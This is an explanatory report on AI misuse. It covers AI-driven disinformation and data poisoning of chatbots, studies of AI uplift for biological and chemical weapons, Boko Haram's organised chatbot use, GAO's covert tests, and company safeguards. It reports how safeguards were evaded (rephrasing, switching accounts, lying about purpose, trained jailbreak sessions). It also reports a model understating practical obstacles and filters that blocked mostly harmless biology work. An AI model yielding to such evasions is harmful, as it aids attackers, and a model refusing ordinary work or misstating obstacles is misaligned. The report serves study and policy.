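In the hours after a terrorist attack, millions of people want to know who did it, and the police often can't say. In *Riot Starter*, Stockwell (2026) calls this gap an information void, which others can exploit to cause confusion and violence. Stockwell also co-wrote *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, which the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published in February 2026 through its security research centre, CETaS.

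According to *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026), the report draws on existing research, interviews with 25 experts and a simulated security incident. It identifies at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI-related falsehoods played a role, including the Southport murders in England and the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia. The methods included deepfakes, bots that imitate people, and data poisoning, which means planting false material in the sources that AI models learn from. The report found that misleading AI content sometimes complicated police work and encouraged violence. Both domestic groups and hostile foreign networks were involved.

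Disinformation can be published for money. The website Channel3Now, which first published a false name for the Southport suspect, existed to generate income, according to *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* (Regent, 2026). The report counted over 2,000 AI-generated sites that look like news. A site like this needs almost no staff, so it can profit from a story without doing the checks a newspaper would.

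Finding AI in 15 crises doesn't show how much difference it made. The researchers looked for cases that involved AI, and a person could have invented a false name just as quickly. AI matters more when a falsehood needs a convincing picture or voice, or when being first depends on publishing automatically.

The report recommends that the British government write a crisis plan specifically for AI, with warning signs to monitor and thresholds for escalating its response. It also recommends formal arrangements for sharing data with AI companies. Chatbots should display prominent warnings when someone asks about an unfolding event, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should set up new channels for sharing information about threats. Ofcom, the communications regulator, should examine how advertising rewards false news.

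The advertising proposal would work best against sites like Channel3Now, which would have little reason to exist without ad revenue, but it would have no effect on a foreign government that is willing to lose money. The warnings are cheap and would help honest users, but people who want to believe a rumour will probably ignore them.

### Supply and demand

Sceptics argue that a shortage of false material never limited disinformation. The internet already held more of it than anyone could read, and a false story spreads when people want to believe it and someone with an audience repeats it. If so, making propaganda easier to produce changes little. The Rybar tweets support this argument, as does the fact that most of OpenAI's other cases got little attention on social media. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that, in mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message varies far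 more than its persuasiveness does.

The 2024 elections, which many people had feared AI would distort, also support the sceptics. Bot farms imitated American voters and spread conspiracy theories, but CETaS found no evidence of a measurable effect on the American result, according to National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns*.

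A small effect could easily have escaped notice. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference* says there is no agreed way to measure what foreign influence operations achieve. If disinformation had shifted 0.5% of votes, no opinion poll could have detected it, but it could have decided a close race. The models of 2024 were also less persuasive than later ones. In the first Hackenburg experiments, GPT-4o's March 2025 version moved people's views about 3.5 points further than its August 2024 version. This makes 2024 a poor guide to later elections, though the sceptics could still be right, since better arguments still need an audience.

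Demand also rises sharply during a war or after an attack, when people search for pictures and there aren't enough real ones. Fabricated war footage in 2026 appears to have had hundreds of millions of views, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare*. One person can account for several views, and many viewers may have recognised the fakes, but these numbers are thousands of times larger than those of the covert accounts that OpenAI banned.

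Chatbots may also weaken the argument about distribution. Propagandists usually have to find an audience, but hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Someone who gets false material into the sources a chatbot uses could reach some of these people without having any followers. CETaS reported data-poisoning attacks on chatbots and attempts to reduce turnout around the elections of 2025. Chatbots are probably the best reason to expect AI to eventually widen disinformation's reach, though the company that controls a chatbot would have far more influence over its answers than any outsider.

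The sceptics also leave out the harm that fakes do to trust in genuine material. If 1 in 100 shocking recordings is fake and nobody can tell which, it is reasonable to believe most of them. If 30 in 100 are fake, a sensible person will doubt them all, including the 70 that are real. This can happen even if no single fake persuades many people, and it helps anyone caught on tape. Bolivia's government was right to deny the fake recording about La Paz's water, but an official caught in a genuine recording could issue the same denial. CETaS warned after the 2024 elections that AI was eroding trust in information, but this effect is hard to separate from the many other reasons people distrust the news.

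## Does AI make biological and chemical attacks easier?

AI can by itself produce the words, pictures and sound that make up fraud and propaganda, but somebody has to physically make a biological or chemical weapon. Biological and chemical attacks are also very rare, so there are no annual loss figures or breach reports to examine, and most of the evidence comes from tests on people who don't want to hurt anyone.

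An attack has five broad stages: wanting to cause mass harm, learning how, getting the materials and equipment, doing the laboratory work, and delivering the weapon to its victims. AI seems most useful in the learning stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that general-purpose models can give detailed instructions, work out why a procedure failed, and advise on technical and regulatory obstacles. That advice could also help an attacker get materials and do the laboratory work.

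Nobody can test every step of a biological or chemical attack. A realistic study might break national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons, and its results could help an attacker. Researchers instead use harmless tasks that need similar skills, so the relevance of every result depends on how well the harmless task represents the dangerous one.

### Language models and design tools

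Most of the biology that language models such as ChatGPT and Claude provide is already on the internet, but according to Bengio and colleagues, the models let a novice find and understand it faster. The models can also supply some of the practical know-how that people usually learn in a lab.

Biological design tools are more specialised. Developers train them on biological data, such as protein sequences, to predict how a molecule will behave or to propose a new one. Researchers recently used one to design a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. It was the first time AI had designed a whole genome.

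Many AI-generated designs fail, so the user needs a laboratory to find out which ones work. This makes the tools much more useful to a trained scientist or a state weapons programme than to a beginner, who would struggle to make even an existing pathogen.

A survey of 375 of these tools found that only 3% had any safeguards against misuse. Bengio and colleagues cite a separate study that judged 23% of the highest-performing tools to have high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, or about one in seven of all the top tools. Restricting the tools would also hinder medical researchers, who use them to develop drugs and vaccines.

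The best future tools may be harder to get. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes a shortage of good training data, which companies are overcoming with private datasets. If progress comes to depend on these private datasets, a few rich companies will own the most capable tools, which won't spread widely.

The distinction between language models and design tools is also becoming less important, because an AI agent can now run a design tool for someone who doesn't know how to use it. There is little research on how much this helps. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, tested an unreleased model on a protein-design task that involved such a tool. After the testers corrected for refusals, the model did about as well as leading models, but it refused so often that they could conclude little else.

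### Answering experts' questions

The weakest evidence comes from question-and-answer tests. The best known, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of questions about how to fix problems in virology experiments. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic reports average scores of 0.221 out of 1 for the experts and 0.58 for Claude Mythos 5.1, which was released in September 2026.

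That is more than two and a half times the experts' average but hardly better than the 0.574 that Claude Mythos Preview scored in April, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of that model's safety tests. The models may have stopped improving at this kind of question, or many of the remaining questions may be unclear or have disputed answers.

In this test, the model answers questions written by experts, without a human user. Zhang and colleagues tested novices using AI. Across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. The 95% confidence interval, from 2.63 to 6.87, excludes a small effect. The models alone were often more accurate than the novices using them.

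### Writing a plan

A planning exercise is closer to an attack, because participants have to combine many answers into a plan that might work. In 2024, OpenAI gave planning tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. Those with GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but the differences were not statistically significant.

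A year later, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Bengio and colleagues report that this time AI provided substantial assistance. They warn that such studies have had small samples and participants who may not represent real attackers. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists no such trial by six other leading companies, although OpenAI's exercise with GPT-4 was similar.

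Anthropic ran further trials for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with 33 biologists with doctorates. Those who used AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 on a virology planning task, compared with 0.37 for those who used only the internet. But none of their plans was complete, and plans written with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 did better than its successor, so differences of about one failure may be due to chance.

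Anthropic asked experts to develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. None of the experts thought it was as good as a world-leading specialist. The exercise had no comparison group, so these ratings don't measure uplift.

The model made mistakes that someone reading a plan could easily miss. Some figures were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and others were guesses. Its answers also described practical obstacles as no problem until users challenged it. Experts usually caught these mistakes, but people who didn't know how to challenge the model included them in their plans. In a real attempt, a novice might discover such a mistake only after weeks of failed work.

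### In the laboratory

The best evidence comes from trials in which people do the physical work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an early pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine experiment with bacteria, using either an AI model or only the internet. The study had about ten participants, so it was useful mainly as practice for larger trials.

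*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial, which took place between June and August 2025. Active Site, an American non-profit, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

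Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The three core tasks were to grow cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, which together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Before the results were known, 77 people forecast them in a survey: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The forecasts in the table come from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

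| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Median forecast for all three tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 40% | 30% |

Chance could easily explain a difference of one person (P = 0.76). The confidence interval for the effect on completing all three tasks is wide enough to include both AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and AI more than doubling it. The researchers had expected far more successes. With so few, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

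Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded with AI than without it, and the AI group successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main results, so it deserves less weight. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is fair for the models of mid-2025.

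The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants had a laboratory and materials, did the tasks separately, and didn't have to hide what they were doing.

### Why good answers weren't enough

Part of the problem was that novices couldn't tell when the model was wrong, or didn't know what to ask next. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the fault. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

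Some skills, such as keeping a workspace sterile and recognising healthy cells, are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

At first the trial seemed to show that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. In the AI group, 56 people had apparently requested the right materials for the DNA task, but only 12 completed it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) challenged this in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* after reading the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces of DNA along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success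 rate among them was 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) for the whole group.

Choosing the pieces requires only a computer, and the models' advice on it was often bad. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, better advice alone could have helped many more people complete this task.

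### What an old null result can show

The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the older models did much worse on badly worded questions. These improvements remove one known cause of failure, but they don't show how many novices would succeed with a 2026 model, because the reanalysis included no new laboratory work.

The trial therefore can't show whether the models of December 2026 help novices. METR counted four new frontier models released while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so results of this kind will usually be about models that companies have already replaced. METR recommends running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model.

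When the forecasters learned the results, they expected only modest progress. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete all three tasks if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These figures now look low, because the forecasters didn't know how many failures came from wrong advice on points that newer models get right. But most of them had overestimated AI the first time, virologists most of all.

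### Precaution without proof

Several companies added stronger protections in 2025 without proof that their models were dangerous. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking. Google DeepMind took extra measures after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning in its tests. According to Bengio and colleagues, the developers couldn't rule out that these models would help novices make weapons.

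The decision makes sense because the companies could no longer rely on question tests, their easiest evidence of safety. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, and a laboratory trial takes far longer than the few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Good filters also take months to build, so a company that starts only after a trial shows danger will be unprotected in the meantime.

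Even a small probability matters when the possible harm is so large. The forecasters put the chance of a human-caused outbreak, including one from a laboratory accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion in 2028 at 0.3%. They raised it to 0.7% assuming a new trial found that AI increased novices' success rate from 5% to 25%. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, the extra 0.4 percentage points would mean 400 more expected deaths that year. Preventing them could justify a company's use of safeguards that frustrate many biology students.

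Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The company finds it difficult to say whether Mythos 5.1 can do this, and assumes that it can. A model reaches the higher one if it could replace the few specialists needed to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not reach it, because the model's original ideas were weak and its judgement was poor.

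That judgement has become harder to make. In June 2026, Anthropic called its similar conclusion about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, which reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, objected that it rested mainly on human evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts. That is a small group for such an important decision, although Anthropic also restricted access to the model's more sensitive biology abilities.

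Precautions also hinder honest scientists. In August, Anthropic began blocking about 85% fewer biology requests on Claude Fable 5 to reduce false alarms (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). It still blocked sensitive work in virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that the old filter had mostly blocked harmless work. By November, biomedical organisations could apply for a less restricted version of the company's best model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

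### Chemical weapons

An attacker might need only a small amount of a contagious pathogen, because it can spread by itself. Harming more people with a chemical weapon means making, storing and delivering more of it, and may also require regulated ingredients. AI advice therefore removes a smaller share of the difficulty than it does for biological weapons, and the worst plausible attack is smaller. But non-state groups have made and used chemical weapons before, so a limited chemical attack may be more realistic than a biological catastrophe.

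There is very little public evidence on how much AI helps with chemical attacks. Bengio and colleagues note that evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones, and the laboratory trials described here were all in biology. The written exercise by Gupta and colleagues did not confirm that AI gives material help with chemical weapons. Only three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1, and their ratings differed too much for an average to mean much. Two thought it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0, meaning it was no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search.

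The best-known demonstration involved a drug-discovery tool that normally avoids toxic molecules. Researchers made it seek them instead, and it generated 40,000 in six hours, according to MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition (2026). This shows how easily someone can misuse a dual-use tool. But these were only designs, and a chemist would still have to work out how to make them. Terrorists already have known poisons to choose from, so new ones would probably interest a state more, if it were trying to avoid detection or treaty controls.

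### How long will hands-on skill be a barrier?

Sceptics say biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skills people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Some experts also think that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures remain serious obstacles for novices. If they are right, better chatbots will make little difference to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

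Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that tacit knowledge covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a procedure reliably and recognise common failures in weeks to months. They estimate that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years, but argue that the simplest route to misuse doesn't require this skill. They add that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that even secondary school students learn laboratory work.

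Most of those students had teachers, working equipment and colleagues to ask, all of which a secretive attacker might lack. Active Site's trial is a better test because its participants had no teacher. More than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be much harder. But fewer than 7% completed all three core tasks. So a novice can learn one skill in eight weeks without help, but rarely several.

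AI coaching is likely to improve. Models can already give advice in real time through video and sound, which should help with the skills that participants preferred to learn from YouTube. Unlike a video, they could also explain why a user's experiment has just failed.

Automated laboratories could also reduce the need for manual skill. AI agents can already operate some equipment, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that they have outperformed the median expert on laboratory-automation tasks. However, a laboratory that does experiments for customers can check who they are and what they order, so an attacker would have to deceive its owner. An attacker who bought the machines instead would need a lot of money.

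The need for hands-on skill will probably not remain a safeguard for long where the work is routine and well documented. The sceptics' case is stronger on undocumented failures and on the difficulty of getting materials and working for months unnoticed. Those obstacles still make a lone novice unlikely to succeed, even if AI teaches every basic technique.

A trained biologist already has the basic skills and may gain more from AI than a beginner. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that worried the company. The planning trial of April 2026 also found that AI helped people with doctorates, but the published laboratory trials tested only novices. METR thinks researchers should start designing trials of experts now, because experts will be much harder to recruit and success will be much harder to measure in work that nobody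 has done before.

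## How are terrorist groups using AI?

Terrorists mostly attack with guns, vehicles and homemade bombs, not with pathogens or nerve agents. They have carried out such attacks for decades without AI, so AI's importance depends on whether it brings them more recruits and money or makes their attacks deadlier. Until the summer of 2026, most public evidence of terrorists using AI was about propaganda.

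### Propaganda and recruitment

In June 2025, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2025) described African terrorist groups' use of AI as "emerging, with little sophistication". One of its examples was Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which used AI to edit videos and written messages. Juelich notes that neo-Nazis also use AI-generated propaganda.

Recruiters, like fraudsters, need only a few people to respond. Suppose, with invented figures, that a video reaches a million people and one in 100,000 joins the group, which gives it ten recruits. If AI lets the group release the video in five more languages, and each version reaches as many people, it gets 60 in total. Reaching that many people is difficult, because new accounts have few followers, as the operators of covert political campaigns found, and platforms have less reason to hesitate over removing terrorist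 material than political opinion.

A model could also talk to sympathisers individually, as it can to victims of romance scams. In the British experiments on political persuasion, a conversation with a model changed more minds than a written message did. But participants only had to shift their views on issues such as transport by a few points on a scale. Joining an armed group means risking prison or death, so the results may not apply to recruitment.

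### Raising money

A briefing on The Republic of Agora (February 2026) surveys how AI could help people finance terrorism and compares Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's rules against it. It also describes a small test of whether leading models refuse overt requests for content about terrorist fundraising and money laundering.

Overt requests are the easiest for a model to refuse. Someone raising money for a terrorist group can hide that purpose by asking for an appeal for war orphans, and the text could be almost identical to one requested openly for the group. A model that refused every overt request might therefore still help terrorists raise money. The harm depends on who receives the donations, which a bank or payment company is more likely to find out.

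Terrorist groups could also raise money through AI-assisted fraud, but they would face the same shortage of money mules as other fraudsters. The money would matter more to a group that holds territory, which has to feed and arm its fighters all year, than to a lone attacker, who may need very little.

### Twenty-seven former members of Boko Haram

Juelich's study, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, came out on 10 July 2026 and gave a very different picture from GNET's. The fullest account of it, HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, describes 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria. Juelich conducted the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists.

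Former members of a jihadist group have good reasons not to discuss it with a stranger. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich says she gained access through almost a decade of work on the group and a lot of effort to build trust.

The interviewees came from both of Boko Haram's rival factions: ISWAP, which is aligned with Islamic State, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS), which many people call Boko Haram. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the tools they used.

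Before an attack, members asked AI to identify captured military equipment, find out why a weapon didn't work and improve explosive devices. They asked it for tactical advice during operations and used it afterwards to review what had gone wrong. They also used it to help keep their plans secret from the enemy. One former fighter explained the appeal in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026): "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

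Some of the questions would have looked innocent. The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle* describes how Boko Haram members attacking a military base on motorcycles had to stop at a defensive trench, and asked AI for help before trying again. ADF Magazine reports that ISWAP commanders wanted to know how to jump such trenches. A stunt rider might ask the same thing, so blocking all such questions would frustrate many legitimate users without hindering Boko Haram much. Requests to make a bomb more powerful are much easier to recognise, but according to the interviewees, the group got answers to those as well.

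### Trainers and AI units

Former members of two Boko Haram factions, ISWAP and JAS, said their factions had received training in using chatbots. Those from ISWAP described repeated in-person sessions held by foreign jihadists between 2023 and 2025. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across ISWAP's territory. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts, taught commanders how to write prompts and get round safeguards, and answered questions afterwards. The former JAS members said their faction's training came through different jihadist contacts.

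Both factions then set up specialist AI units behind the front line. Members asked the models questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained others. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from contacts outside Nigeria who had links to Islamic State. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools and had to pass their questions up the chain of command. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* quotes Juelich telling AFP that the factions had "institutionalised" AI.

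A unit like this can keep its knowledge when a member dies or defects. It also gets far more practice than the participants in most studies of uplift. In Active Site's laboratory trial, many novices never showed the model a picture of their work. Someone who questions chatbots full-time would probably learn within days to share such pictures, so trials of beginners may underestimate what an organised group can get from the same model.

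The arrangement also has weaknesses. If only a few people can use the tools, a raid that captures them and their laptops could set the whole faction back. Subscriptions leave payment records, and the contacts abroad who pay may live where police can reach them.

Boko Haram members said that models sometimes refused their requests, but they didn't consider this a serious obstacle. Trained users rephrased their requests, asked the foreign trainers for help or changed accounts. A method that worked for one user could spread to the rest, so a company that tests its model by having one person spend an afternoon trying to get around its refusals would miss most of these workarounds.

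### How reliable are the accounts?

The study's main weakness is that it depends on what former members remembered and chose to tell. They may exaggerate how sophisticated their group was, or prefer to say that a machine designed the bombs. Most were probably also describing events from a year or more before. ADF Magazine reports that they were last involved with the groups in 2024, yet the training they described continued into 2025. Either some left later or part of the testimony is second-hand.

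The sample also can't show how common AI use is within Boko Haram, because the interviewees were commanders and technical specialists, the people most likely to have seen it. The factions kept it from most others. Interviewing them was a sensible way to learn how the units worked, but their accounts don't show that most of Boko Haram's attacks involve AI.

On the other hand, Juelich interviewed 27 people about twice each, for a total of 57 interviews, which gave a chance to return to earlier answers and look for contradictions. Members of two warring factions described AI units and outside trainers. They might all have exaggerated, but they are unlikely to have invented the same organisational details independently, so the basic claim that both factions used chatbots in an organised way is credible.

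It is much harder to tell what difference the chatbots made. Former members reported more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. One said the group had once sent 200 fighters and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. But a commander could think of sending fewer fighters after such losses without a chatbot, and the account leaves out whether the smaller attacks achieved as much.

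The foreign trainers make the comparison even harder. Juelich thinks AI know-how spreads between jihadist groups through the same routes that weapons skills, drone knowledge and tactics have long taken. If the visitors who taught ISWAP to use chatbots also knew about explosives, that knowledge, rather than the chatbots, could have improved its bombs. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need a faction that received the same visitors but no laptops, and none is available.

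Juelich doesn't measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities, or claim that it made possible any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. The conversations would at least show how good the advice was, and the companies are the most likely to have them.

### Fast adoption and slow effects

Propaganda is meant to be public, so researchers can collect it and look for signs of AI, but they can't see a commander's private questions to a chatbot. This probably explains much of the gap between GNET's 2025 description and Juelich's 2026 one. GNET described ISWAP using AI to edit videos, but if the interviewees are right, the group had by then been sending commanders to AI training for up to two years. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* also contrasts the new findings with well-documented uses in propaganda and recruitment.

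The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a calmer assessment on the same day as Juelich's study. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) argues that AI "will not transform terrorism overnight" but will probably lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning. Subrahmanian also expects AI to improve counterterrorism tools and increase the risks that come with surveillance.

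Juelich describes adoption as much faster than people had thought. This is compatible with Subrahmanian's forecast, because a group can adopt a tool quickly and still improve slowly. Boko Haram's case fits the forecast quite well, since the group was already making bombs and attacking bases, and its former members report better ways of doing the same things.

Gradual change can still cause many deaths. If a group carries out ten attacks a year that kill ten people each, and AI makes each attack 20% deadlier, 20 more people die every year, even though no single attack would look unusual.

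The models have also improved a lot since the period the interviewees described. A group that found the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 useful has good reason to try the current ones, and it already has people trained to use them. Safeguards have changed too, and Juelich's study doesn't assess whether the old ways around them still work.

### The test by US investigators

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, put the questions to the models itself, which Juelich couldn't do. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to study malicious uses of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used AI platforms as of April 2026.

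With advice from experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each. The published results call the platforms A, B, C and D, so readers can't tell which company's model produced which plan.

All four platforms produced a plan in less than 12 hours. Both bomb plans named a building in a major city, with an exact date and time. The grid plans, one with a drone and one with firearms, named particular substations. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), both bomb plans also included ways to avoid police attention.

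In every test the platform refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but GAO's investigators got round these safeguards with common techniques. GAO tried each of the four platforms only once. If safeguards stopped half of all such attempts, four successes in a row would happen about 6% of the time. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that a determined investigator could often get through in spring 2026, but four tests are too few to rank the companies or estimate a failure rate.

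GAO acknowledges in its summary that the information wasn't new. The platforms added speed by putting it together within hours rather than weeks or months. That would be a large saving, but GAO had no comparison group doing the same planning with only a search engine. The test shows what the models would produce, but the comparison with weeks or months is closer to an expert's estimate than to a measurement of how much the models help.

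GAO has accepted a request from Representative August Pfluger for a separate review of a more useful question, how AI has changed what violent extremists can do. When MeriTalk reported the request, GAO had not started the review because it was waiting for staff to finish other work.

Getting help took less persistence in an earlier test. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a study of ten chatbots in which its researchers and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence. According to GMA Network, eight of the ten gave help in more than half of their responses, including advice on targets and weapons. This is a lower bar than GAO's, since a chatbot can give such help without producing a complete plan. But the result is more worrying in one way, because an angry teenager is far less likely than a trained investigator to spend hours getting round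 refusals.

### How the companies replied

*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the companies mostly responded to GAO's findings by saying they are still improving their products. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, but said it couldn't verify the findings. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains". SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release.

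Google's reply would apply to almost any careful test, since GAO needed about seven months to check its results, hear from the companies and publish. The reply would be stronger if someone had repeated the test on the newer models and failed to reproduce the results. Anthropic's point about verification is fair, as GAO withheld details to avoid helping attackers, though ABC News reports that GAO shared findings with companies that asked. A terrorist would also lie about the purpose, as the Chinese hackers who used Claude in 2025 did.

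### From a plan to an attack

GAO called the plans viable after research, surveillance, site visits and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad. These checks are a much better test of a plan than asking whether it sounds convincing. GAO still found mistakes. One platform put roads in the wrong place, and in another case high walls would have made the targets hard to see.

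An attacker could discover and correct such mistakes by visiting the site, but a guard or camera might notice them on any visit. Someone who trusts the model and skips the visit may find the way blocked by a wall. Bomb-making instructions can likewise satisfy an expert but fail when followed by someone who has never built anything of the kind, or kill that person before any attack. GAO rightly didn't build the devices, so it couldn't measure how often this would happen.

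The attacker also has to obtain the materials, keep the project secret and go through with it. AI may make secrecy harder, because someone who pushes past several refusals on a company's platform, and perhaps loses an account, leaves a record that searching library books wouldn't. That record is useful only if somebody looks at it before the attack, and it doesn't exist if the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

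Boko Haram had already overcome most of these obstacles. It had weapons, fighters who were willing to die and territory where it could work undisturbed. Its bomb-makers could test a model's suggestion, see what happened and ask again, which let them find out when the model was wrong. A mediocre answer is more useful to such a group than an excellent plan is to a novice working alone. For the same reason, it is worrying that some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, although the group has so far used AI for conventional ones.

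ABC News reports that Anthropic disclosed a case in September 2026 in which users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. A missile needs precise parts and extensive testing, and presumably no chatbot could make up for a lack of either.

Mass shootings are at the other extreme, because someone who already has a gun needs little more than a place and a time. Gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI in planning their attacks, according to authorities cited by ABC News. Other gunmen have carried out attacks without it, so AI may have made no difference to whether these took place. If it did, it may have made an undecided person feel that the plan would work.

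## What can AI companies do against misuse?

The warning attributed to CSER included a call for stronger safety measures from technology companies but listed none. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI on 28 August 2026, lists five practices that companies already use: filtering the data a model learns from, training the model afterwards to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, controlling who has access, and testing it before release.

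*Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's older guide for policymakers, concluded that no such method was wholly reliable. The methods fail in different ways, and some stop working once anyone can download the model.

### Filtering what the model learns

A language model learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. Before training, a company can remove dangerous material, such as detailed work on making pathogens more harmful, so that the model never learns it and can't reveal it, however cleverly someone words the request.

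In 2025 a team from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), AISI and the University of Oxford tested this in the paper *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien, a member of the team, writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that even simple filtering seems to keep unsafe knowledge out of a model, though he notes limitations and open questions.

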